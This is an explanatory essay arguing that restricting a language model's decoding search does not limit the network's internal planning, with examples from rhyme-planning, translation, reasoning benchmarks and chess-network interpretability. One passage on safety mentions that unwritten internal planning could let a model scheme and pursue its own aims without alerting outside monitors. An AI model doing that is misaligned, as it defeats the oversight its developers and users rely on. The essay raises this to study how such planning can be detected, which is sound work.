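# Limits on decoding search and limits on a language model's internal planning

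## How a language model generates text and where it can look ahead

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a separate and much simpler program picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Either the program or the network can look ahead. The program may try several continuations before choosing one, and the network may work out something about later text while computing its next prediction. Engineers can restrict the program with a setting. Whether that also restricts the network is a separate question, and people sometimes confuse the two kinds of limit.

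Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at every step, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The program that picked the tokens never compared alternative versions of the line, yet the line rhymes and makes sense. The model may have written six words that fit the first line and only then found a seventh that fit and rhymed. Or it may have already selected "rabbit" before writing "His", and written the six words to lead up to it. The same line could result from either process, so the output alone can't show which one occurred.

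### One step of generation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the loop with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks "all" and appends it, and on the next run the network gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The model's earlier output is now part of the context, just as the user's words are. Models that generate text left to right like this are called autoregressive, and they are the most common kind. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model has to commit to its decisions in sequence and has difficulty revisiting a token once it has produced it. Diffusion models, the alternative, refine many positions over repeated passes.

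One run of the network, from input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, is a forward pass. It begins with a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, attention moves information between positions in the text, and small networks known as multi-layer perceptrons process each position by itself. The vectors that come out of the layers are the model's activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, with z for the final activation and W for the matrix, the last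 step reads:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W z)

The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during generation. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Each pass produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The decoding rule then selects one token, which is added to the input for the next pass.

A transformer carries more than the text from one pass to the next. At every layer, attention computes two vectors from the activation at each position: a key, which affects how strongly later positions draw on that position, and a value, which is what they receive from it. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the formulas k = W_K h and v = W_V h, where h is the activation and W_K and W_V are weight matrices. The system stores these vectors in a cache, which it fills for the whole prompt in one pass and then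 extends by one entry per layer and attention head for each new token. According to *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a stored pair may contribute to every later step of decoding.

When the model is about to follow "His hunger" with "was", the pass can read both the earlier tokens and what the network computed at the line break. If the network arrived at "rabbit" there, that result stays available for the whole line, although no token written so far shows it. The cache saves computation but holds nothing that the text does not determine. Activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so a system that discarded the cache and recomputed it would get the same values, apart from rounding differences. Each layer can read only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so the top layer's output can return to the bottom of the stack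 only through the chosen token. This limits how long a chain of hidden computation can grow, and the maximum length is called opaque serial depth.

### What the decoding settings change

Decoding is the procedure outside the network that turns next-token distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. The best-known adjustment, temperature, divides the scores by a constant before the softmax. A temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding, a temperature of one leaves the distribution unchanged, and high temperatures make the probabilities more equal. At any temperature, the program extends a single text and never revises earlier tokens.

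In beam search, the program keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, scores the results by their total probability and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). The number of texts it keeps is the beam's width, and greedy decoding is beam search with a width of one. The beam's length is the number of tokens the search adds before the program commits to a text, and it commonly covers the whole output.

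A made-up example shows how a wider beam can find a more probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.5 and token B has 0.4, and the best next token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a two-token text of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of width two keeps both A and B for another step and finds the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this tendency to prune good sequences early as the main weakness of greedy search. Beam search still ranks texts by probability, so it favors text that wins a game or persuades a reader only to the extent that the network's probabilities already reflect those qualities.

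Rollouts can take such outcomes into account directly. The program continues each candidate for several tokens, or to the end, scores the result and uses the score to choose the current token. The score may come from a second model that judges correctness or style. Best-of-N is a cruder method in which the program generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search tries many continuations and explores promising branches more. Here, "decoding search" refers to all of these methods and to any other comparison of candidate continuations outside the network.

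Chain of thought, a separate mechanism, is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. It doesn't require comparing candidate continuations, so greedy decoding can produce it. It gives the model more forward passes before it has to answer, and intermediate results return to the first layer as tokens. A reasoning budget caps the number of those tokens. Unlike a narrower beam, this cap reduces the room the model has for intermediate work.

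These decoding settings determine which passes run and which token goes into the next one. They don't change the weights or what any given pass computes. Given the same tokens, the network returns the same distribution whether the program then takes the top token, draws one at random or keeps the result as one of ten beams. Switching from a beam of width ten to greedy decoding removes nine partial texts, but the pass on the remaining text is the same. By contrast, cache eviction, a memory-saving method that deletes some of the stored keys and values, does change what later passes compute, because they can no longer read what it deleted.

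### Planning inside the network

Internal planning is computation inside the network in which anticipated later output or outcomes influence the present choice. A small Sudoku from Noci and colleagues illustrates its two forms. Based on the filled cells alone, the first blank could hold 1 or 3, but a later blank can hold only 3, so the first must be 1. A network that fills the blanks in order and gets the first one right may have used online lookahead, which means representing future steps while running on the current case. Here, it would have represented the later cell before it answered. The network may instead have used amortised planning, which means making good long-range choices from judgements learned in training, without working through future steps at run time. In that case, it would have been trained on so many boards that the arrangement of filled cells favours 1 directly, without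 its activations representing the later cell.

Researchers who look for planning inside language models have mostly looked for online lookahead, which they define strictly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. First, the model must have a representation of a specific token or concept beyond the next token, and that representation must cause the model to produce that token. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that the token fits. In the paper's simplest example, the model is given "Someone who handles financial records is" and should write "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" is coming.

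The second condition excludes many cases in which a model represents a future token. For example, a network reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it would write "is" next anyway, so the representation doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen also ask for causal evidence, since being able to decode a future token from the activations is very little evidence of planning. Future tokens could easily be decoded from a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though its task requires no planning.

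Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, similarly distinguish forward planning, which creates a representation of the goal, from backward planning, which uses that representation to generate the words leading up to the goal. They call planning implicit when the representation is in the model's activations and explicit when it appears in the output, as in a chain of thought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future token is active early and influences the tokens leading up to it.

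With definitions like these, an experiment can test where the model chose its rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats each combination of layer and position as a possible site. It replaces the activation at that site with one from a run heading for a different rhyme. If the output shifts substantially towards the new rhyme, the network was using the information at that site.

These definitions exclude amortised planning. A network could steer well towards distant results without representing a particular target that an experimenter could find and swap, and it would then fail every test. A negative result is therefore evidence against online lookahead of the kind tested, but much weaker evidence about whether the model's choices help produce distant results.

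The planning horizon is how many steps ahead an anticipated output or outcome affects the present choice. For "an accountant" it is one word. For the couplet it is six words if "rabbit" already influenced the choice of "His", and close to zero if the model improvised. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) pairs the horizon with a second property, branch awareness, which means that the network represents several plausible continuations before committing to one. A network could have either property without the other. It might anticipate a single distant word, or represent several options for only the next two words. Both properties describe the network's activations and are defined without reference to the width or length of a beam.

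### From the decoder to the model

The confusion can be put in one sentence: the decoder compares no continuations, so the model considers none.

Some specialists have started from the assumption that a language model does little or no planning as it writes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected Claude to write a couplet word by word, without much forethought until the end of the line. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes an attempt to recognise machine-written text by its lack of foresight, on the hypothesis that a model generating text from left to right has no plan for the sentence. The final detector did not include this method.

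Noci and colleagues argue that training on next-token prediction forces the model to commit at every step, which prevents it from exploring several continuations. In their remedy, the network feeds its own activations back into its input for a few steps before the decoder picks certain tokens, and it is trained to predict later tokens during those steps. The decoder still emits one token at a time without comparing continuations, so all of the added lookahead takes place in the activations.

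Two other arguments that models are short-sighted often appear alongside this one and need separate answers. The first concerns what training rewards. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mention that training on the next token seems to suggest myopia. The second concerns how much a model can compute in one pass. Maar and colleagues quote the sceptical view that a system spending constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This argument has some force, since a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation per token, but that limit is the same under greedy decoding as under beam search of any width.

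Limits on planning matter for safety because a developer may cite them as a reason to trust a system. The argument is that a model that cannot look more than a few steps ahead cannot carry out a long deception. Hanna and Ameisen describe the corresponding worry that planning a model never writes down could let it scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, without alerting outside monitors. Greedy decoding or a narrow beam is not evidence against such planning, because these settings describe only the program that picks the tokens. To support the argument, the developer needs evidence about what the network computes before that program runs.

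## Whether a limit on decoding search limits the model's planning

Written out in full, the inference from a restricted decoder to a short-sighted model has three lines:

1. The decoder compares no continuations.
2. All comparison of continuations happens in the decoder.
3. Therefore, the choice of each token reflects no future step.

Line 1 is true of greedy decoding by definition and roughly true of a narrow beam. Line 2 claims that the network's probabilities contain no information about what might come later. The argument depends on this claim, but nothing about greedy decoding supports it, because the decoder would run the same way whether or not the claim were true.

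The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if line 2 is true, because amortised planning favours tokens that lead to good results even though it involves no comparison at run time. Ruling this out would require the premise that the future can affect a choice only through a comparison in the decoder.

Some explanations depend on this premise, though authors seldom state it. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* attributes the poor long-range coherence of generated text to a decoder that picks tokens greedily, without looking ahead. This explanation holds only if the network's probabilities don't already favour words that lead to coherent text, because otherwise the same decoder would produce it.

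### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. A network, P, gives the first token a 0.6 probability of being A and a 0.4 probability of being B. After A, the endings A1 and A2 each have probability 0.5. After B, the ending B1 has probability 0.9 and B2 has 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and then one of its endings, which produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. As in the earlier example, a beam of width two finds a more probable text, B followed by B1, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. So far the example seems to support the inference from limited search to limited planning, since greedy decoding missed the likely ending one step after B and the wider beam found it.

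Now suppose that the texts also earn rewards: 0.2 for A1 and for A2, 1 for B1 and 0 for B2. Another network, R, scores each token by the best reward still reachable after it, which is 0.2 for A and 1 for B. A softmax at temperature 0.5 turns the scores into probabilities:

p(B) = e^(1/0.5) / (e^(1/0.5) + e^(0.2/0.5)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.49) ≈ 0.83

Greedy decoding therefore picks B. The same rule gives B1 a probability of 0.88 at the next step, so greedy decoding picks B1 and earns the full reward. The decoder followed the best two-step path by taking the larger of two probabilities at each step, without comparing continuations.

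| Text | Reward | Probability under P | Probability under R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A wider beam does not change R's output, because B1 is already R's most probable text. All of the foresight goes into computing the 0.83. R could do this by online lookahead or by amortised planning, and the decoder would receive the same number in either case.

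*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a system that can look ahead even if its decoder does no search. One language model generates possible continuations, and a transformer takes them as input before it predicts the next word. The decoder still receives a single distribution and could pick from it greedily. On several tasks, this system did better than ordinary transformers with more parameters. An ordinary transformer gets no such continuations, so any lookahead it has must come from its own activations.

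### Why the example generalises

The construction works for any task with a fixed vocabulary, a maximum length and a score for every complete text. The value of a complete text is its score, and the value of a partial text is the highest value among its one-token extensions. Working backwards from the complete texts gives every partial text a value equal to the best score still reachable from it. The construction then uses a next-token distribution that always gives the most probability to a token that leads to an extension with the highest value. Greedy decoding therefore never moves to a text of lower value, so it ends with the best score the task allows.

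So for any finite task, however long, some next-token distribution makes greedy decoding optimal. A narrow decoder therefore sets no general limit on how far ahead a model can choose well. Any limit has to come from what the network can compute and what it has learned.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a related result about whole distributions. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so it takes the whole text into account by construction. They show that any such model over texts of limited length has an exact next-token equivalent. Its score for a token is

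q(text so far, token) = r(text so far, token) + V(text so far plus token)

Here r is the immediate reward for the token, and V is a soft maximum over everything that could follow it, so each token's score already includes the value of its possible continuations. They conclude that a next-token model can look ahead "provided that we can learn q appropriately".

A soft maximum isn't quite the same as the best reachable reward, and the difference matters for greedy decoding. In the example above, using a soft maximum would give B a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.83, because A's value would count both of its endings. If A had six endings worth 0.2 each, A would overtake B, and greedy decoding would take the worse branch. The equivalence that Blondel and colleagues prove guarantees that sampling token by token reproduces the whole-text distribution, but the guarantee for greedy decoding requires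 values based on the single best ending.

### Predicting text that someone planned

The result depends on the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a text exactly equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a network's next-token probabilities were all correct for human writing, sampling from them would produce each whole text as often as human writers do, including texts that took forethought to write.

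Suppose a poet chooses the last word of a line before writing the first. The correct probability for the first word is then

p(first word) = sum over last words of p(last word) × p(first word | last word)

with everything conditional on the poem so far. To get this right for a poem unlike any in its training data, a network may need something equivalent to a forecast of the last word. Predicting a planner's next word exactly can therefore require anticipating the plan. It doesn't always require it, because in a familiar context the network could simply have learned how often each first word occurs.

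Greedy decoding picks the most probable word using the same probabilities, so any forecast built into them affects its choice, even though its output doesn't reproduce the frequencies of human writing. The argument is limited, however, because training on prediction rewards forecasting the writer's plan but doesn't by itself reward choosing words that serve a goal of the model's own.

### What the existence argument leaves unproved

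The proof shows that a suitable distribution exists, but not that a network of realistic size can represent it, that training would find it, or that any existing model has it.

The most obvious obstacle is size, because the backward calculation treats the distribution as a table with an entry for every partial text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, note that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. A network must therefore approximate the values with a rule it can store and run. Blondel and colleagues show that, for any error tolerance, some transformer keeps every token score within it, but their result relies on internal vectors that grow with the vocabulary. Their experiments used tiny models, for which they could compute the exact answer. They also acknowledge that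 q has to both score the next token and summarise all possible futures while reading only the past.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) identifies a limit that training can't remove. A standard model computes each next-token probability in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Some distributions have next-token probabilities that are too hard to compute in that time, so a standard model can't represent them unless its parameters grow faster than any such power as texts get longer. Beam search doesn't get around this limit, because running a polynomial-time network a polynomial number of times still takes polynomial time.

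Networks with the same decoder can also differ in what they have learned. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one arm, where the first step depends on tracing the whole arm. Networks that write from left to right could learn the task, but the number of training examples they needed grew steeply with the size of the graph. Such a network picks the wrong arm early in training and the right one later, although it writes one token at a time throughout.

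The existence argument shows that a limit on decoding search does not necessarily limit the model's planning. Only evidence about a particular model can settle whether that model is short-sighted.

### What beam search looks for

Widening a beam is also a poor way to give a model foresight about a goal, because beam search looks for probable text. In the two-token example, the most probable text under P happened to earn the highest reward. If the rewards of B's endings were swapped, so that B1 earned 0 and B2 earned 1, the beam of width two would still return B1 and earn 0, while greedy decoding would still earn 0.2. With a version of R built for the new rewards, greedy decoding would return B2 and earn 1.

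Machine translation research provides an example of this mismatch. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran the search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German transformer and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

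| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was no text at all. Suppose each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008, so if the network gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. This happened most often with long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search did well because they failed to find the most probable output.

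Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked what beam search does optimise, given that it works better than exact search. They started with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and added a penalty to the usual objective:

log p(text) − λ × sum over tokens of (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available)²

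As λ grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the most probable next token outweighs any gain, so the highest-scoring text is the one greedy decoding finds. Applying a similar penalty to sets of texts gives beam search. Meister and colleagues propose that small beams work well because they tend to produce text with evenly spread surprisal. Research on human language suggests that people prefer such text.

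In their English–French results, BLEU fell from 36.42 with a beam width of 5 to 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500. Penalising uneven surprisal kept the score above 35 at width 500. Without the penalty, cutting the width from 500 to 5 more than doubled the score, when it should have made the translations worse if beam width measured a model's foresight.

These findings are about translation models from 2019 and 2020, and Meister and colleagues note that larger models prefer the empty text less often. A milder gap between probable text and good text has persisted. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power α, so a higher α favours the most probable answers more strongly. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, was highest at α = 4, and raising α further to favour the single most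 probable answer didn't help.

### The case for calling autoregressive decoding myopic

Several research groups have described left-to-right generation as short-sighted, and they have evidence that adding search outside the model improves results. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as confined to token-by-token, left-to-right decisions, which can make them fail at tasks that need strategic lookahead. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) calls next-token predictors ill-suited to planning in practice, citing Bubeck and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-4, among others.

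Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, one solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation.

In their alternative, the model proposes several next equations and then rates whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. A search program keeps the most promising options. Keeping five options at each step raised the success rate to 74%, and keeping only one gave 45%. Taking the best of 100 ordinary chains of thought gave 49%.

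This is good evidence that GPT-4 chose its first equations without foresight. It could often recognise a dead end when prompted, but its choice of equation didn't reflect that knowledge. Generating text left to right doesn't by itself explain the failure, since a network that gave the highest probability to a workable first equation would have succeeded with the same decoding loop. Some of the gain may also come from the extra reasoning written in the ratings, as the result when only one option was kept suggests.

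*Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit case, referring to the "inherent myopic nature of autoregressive decoding". It draws on control theory, where a good controller chooses each action by anticipating its results. In the paper's notation, such a controller uses p(action | history, future), while a language model provides only p(action | history).

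The notation makes the difference look larger than it is. A controller acts before the future happens, so it has to compute its predictions from the history and from information about the world. A function of the history alone can include those predictions, as network R does. Ma and colleagues allow for this possibility by testing the hypothesis that language models plan ahead by themselves.

Their test compares the probability of the text that a model writes greedily with the probability of the best text that beam search or their own method can find. If the gap exceeds 0.01, they count the example as myopic. For Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 62.8% of examples were myopic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 59.1% on the harder MATH set. On GSM8K, the rate was 76.5% among wrong answers and 57.3% among correct ones.

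This gap measures how much less probable a text is than the most probable one, which may have nothing to do with a goal. Network P has a gap of 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 and counts as myopic. It has the same gap after the rewards are swapped, when the more probable text is the worse choice. By the same standard, a translation model could count as myopic for writing a good sentence when an empty output is more probable. More than half of the correct GSM8K answers were "myopic", which suggests that the label doesn't identify a failure to plan. The rate was higher among wrong answers, which shows that probability and correctness are related on these problems.

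In another test, which bears more directly on foresight, they compared Llama-3's probabilities for the steps of a solution with human judgements of whether each step was correct. The first wrong step typically scored about as well as a correct one, and the scores did not become clearly lower until a few steps later.

### What Predictive-Decoding adds

Ma and colleagues developed Predictive-Decoding to supply the missing warning from outside the model. At each step, the program has the model write several possible continuations, each a few steps long. It then picks one at random, favoring those to which the model assigns higher probability, and keeps only its first step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks.

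| Task | Model | Usual decoding | Beam search | Predictive-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3 8B | 71.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3 8B | 29.7 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3 70B | 90.1 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3 70B | 43.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3 8B | 44.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 38.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1 70B | 19.4 | not reported | 44.0 |

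Most of the gains from Predictive-Decoding are substantial, although it made DeepSeek Coder worse on MBPP. On GSM8K with Llama-3 8B, it used about 21 times as much computation as standard decoding, and beam search used about three times as much as Predictive-Decoding.

Looking further ahead helped much more on HumanEval than on GSM8K. On HumanEval, looking one step ahead gave 45.1%, barely better than usual decoding, and looking six steps ahead gave 57.3%. On GSM8K, one step of foresight already gave 77.0%, and six steps added only 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues take the modest foresight needed on GSM8K as a sign that language models already have a "partial capability to plan ahead".

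So outside search can add foresight that a model's own choices lack. The size of the gain reflects how much foresight was missing on a given task, but it doesn't show that the model had none. The same network also generates, one token at a time, the continuations that supply the extra foresight.

Probability is again only a stand-in for success. When Ma and colleagues scored continuations with a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, Llama-3 8B reached 87.9% on GSM8K. Using the same scoring model only to rank finished answers gave 85.9%, so most of the improvement over usual decoding came from a better measure of success.

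### Moving foresight from the decoder into the weights

Work on Karan and Du's sampling method clarifies the boundary between the decoder and the network. The method raises the probability of each complete text to a power α, while lowering the temperature sharpens each choice separately. In network P, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.84. Using the corresponding power, α = 4, gives B a slight lead at 0.51, because B leads to the single most probable text.

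Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that these two methods differ by one number per candidate token. That number is the sum of the probabilities of all the token's possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the example, it is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for A and 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.656 for B. Multiplying the sharpened probabilities by these numbers and rescaling makes B more likely than A. Ji and colleagues estimate the numbers by sampling continuations from the model. A network that had learned to output the corrected probabilities would produce the same texts without outside search.

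The correction may matter at relatively few tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that sampling by whole texts differs from a model's own distribution mainly at scattered clusters of tokens where the model is uncertain. Elsewhere, one continuation dominates and looking ahead changes little.

Karan and Du compared their sampling method, which works outside the model, with further training of the model's weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, solved 49.6% of the MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with their method. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems, it solved 78.5% without their method. On the programming problems of HumanEval, which that training didn't cover, the model solved 57.3% with their method and 53.7% after the training.

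Changing the weights therefore improved accuracy on mathematics at least as much as adding search to the decoder did. The trained model doesn't use an outside sampler, so a ban on one would not affect its accuracy. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the trained network anticipates later steps or just makes fewer mistakes at each one.

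## Chess and puzzle networks that play without external search

Games are a cleaner test of internal planning than text. A chess program usually combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search procedure that tries out moves and replies. Researchers can set the amount of search to zero and use ratings to measure how well the network plays alone. A strong engine can also work out the best line of play, which gives researchers a sequence of future moves to look for in the network's activations.

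Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Removing external search can therefore remove most of a program's advantage over weaker players, though some networks still play very well without it.

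### A network trained on a search engine's judgements

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million games on the online chess site Lichess. For each legal move, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. Computing the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformers learned to reproduce the estimates from the position and the move, without seeing the lines Stockfish had examined.

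To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and takes the highest score:

chosen move = the legal move a with the largest Q(position, a)

Here Q is the predicted chance of winning. The program compares moves without trying out the opponent's replies, so any allowance for those replies must already be in Q. Network R in the two-token example worked the same way.

The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Memorised positions can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

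Ruoss and colleagues call the model's rating against people grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this "outruns the evidence", because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Against other programs on Lichess, the same model's rating was only 2299. *CHSM8* (2026) tested it against Stockfish and puts its rating at 2505.

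Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a network identifies promising moves and evaluates the positions the search reaches.

| Player | Rating without outside search | Rating with outside search |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | not applicable |
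| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | not applicable | 2711 |
| Leela, move-choosing network | 2292 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network | 1777 | 2470 |

Leela and AlphaZero ran 400 simulations per move when they searched. The transformer finished 412 Elo points behind the Stockfish setting that produced its training data, which implies an expected score of about 9% against that setting. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger models would close the gap.

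A chess program without search can beat one that searches. In *CHSM8*, the network ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search, which took 30 times as long per move. Two of the *CHSM8* models, using one forward pass per move, still beat ChessLFM with search by 50 to 70 points in direct matches.

The transformer can play without external search because training compressed the results of Stockfish's earlier searches into its weights. A developer therefore can't remove those results by switching off search during play. This is the clearest case of amortised planning, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the activations, so the network may also have done some lookahead during play.

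The model sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning, which fits the amortised account. In these positions, several moves could all score close to 100%, and the network had no record of which winning plan it had started, so it sometimes switched between plans. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so the full games weren't entirely free of outside search.

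### Future moves in Leela's activations

Ratings can't show whether a network represents later moves while choosing the current one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in Leela's move-choosing network. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that takes in one position and returns a probability for every legal move. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine or change the activations for a particular square.

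Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. They therefore studied only difficult tactical positions in which the network finds the right move, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both players. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

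Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which *Where's the Plan?* also uses on rhymes. They made a small change to each position that affected the best move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations of one square at a time from the changed position into a run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

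They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

Other heads followed the way particular pieces move. For puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads. The log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

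Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Such high accuracy was possible because they chose puzzles that had one best line and in which the network had already found the first move of that line.

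### Later results on Leela

The lookahead that Jenner and colleagues found reaches further in some positions than in others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square affected the network's choice of current move in most kinds of puzzle. The probe predicted the seventh move only weakly, which suggests that this move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

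The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single attention head had little effect. Jenner and colleagues' sample favoured captures on the first move's square. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of their selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects they measured were also weaker when these two moves landed on different squares.

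Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle, which left open whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz examined 609 puzzles for signs of a second line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which would be expected if the network represented both.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that lookahead doesn't always determine the move. They passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

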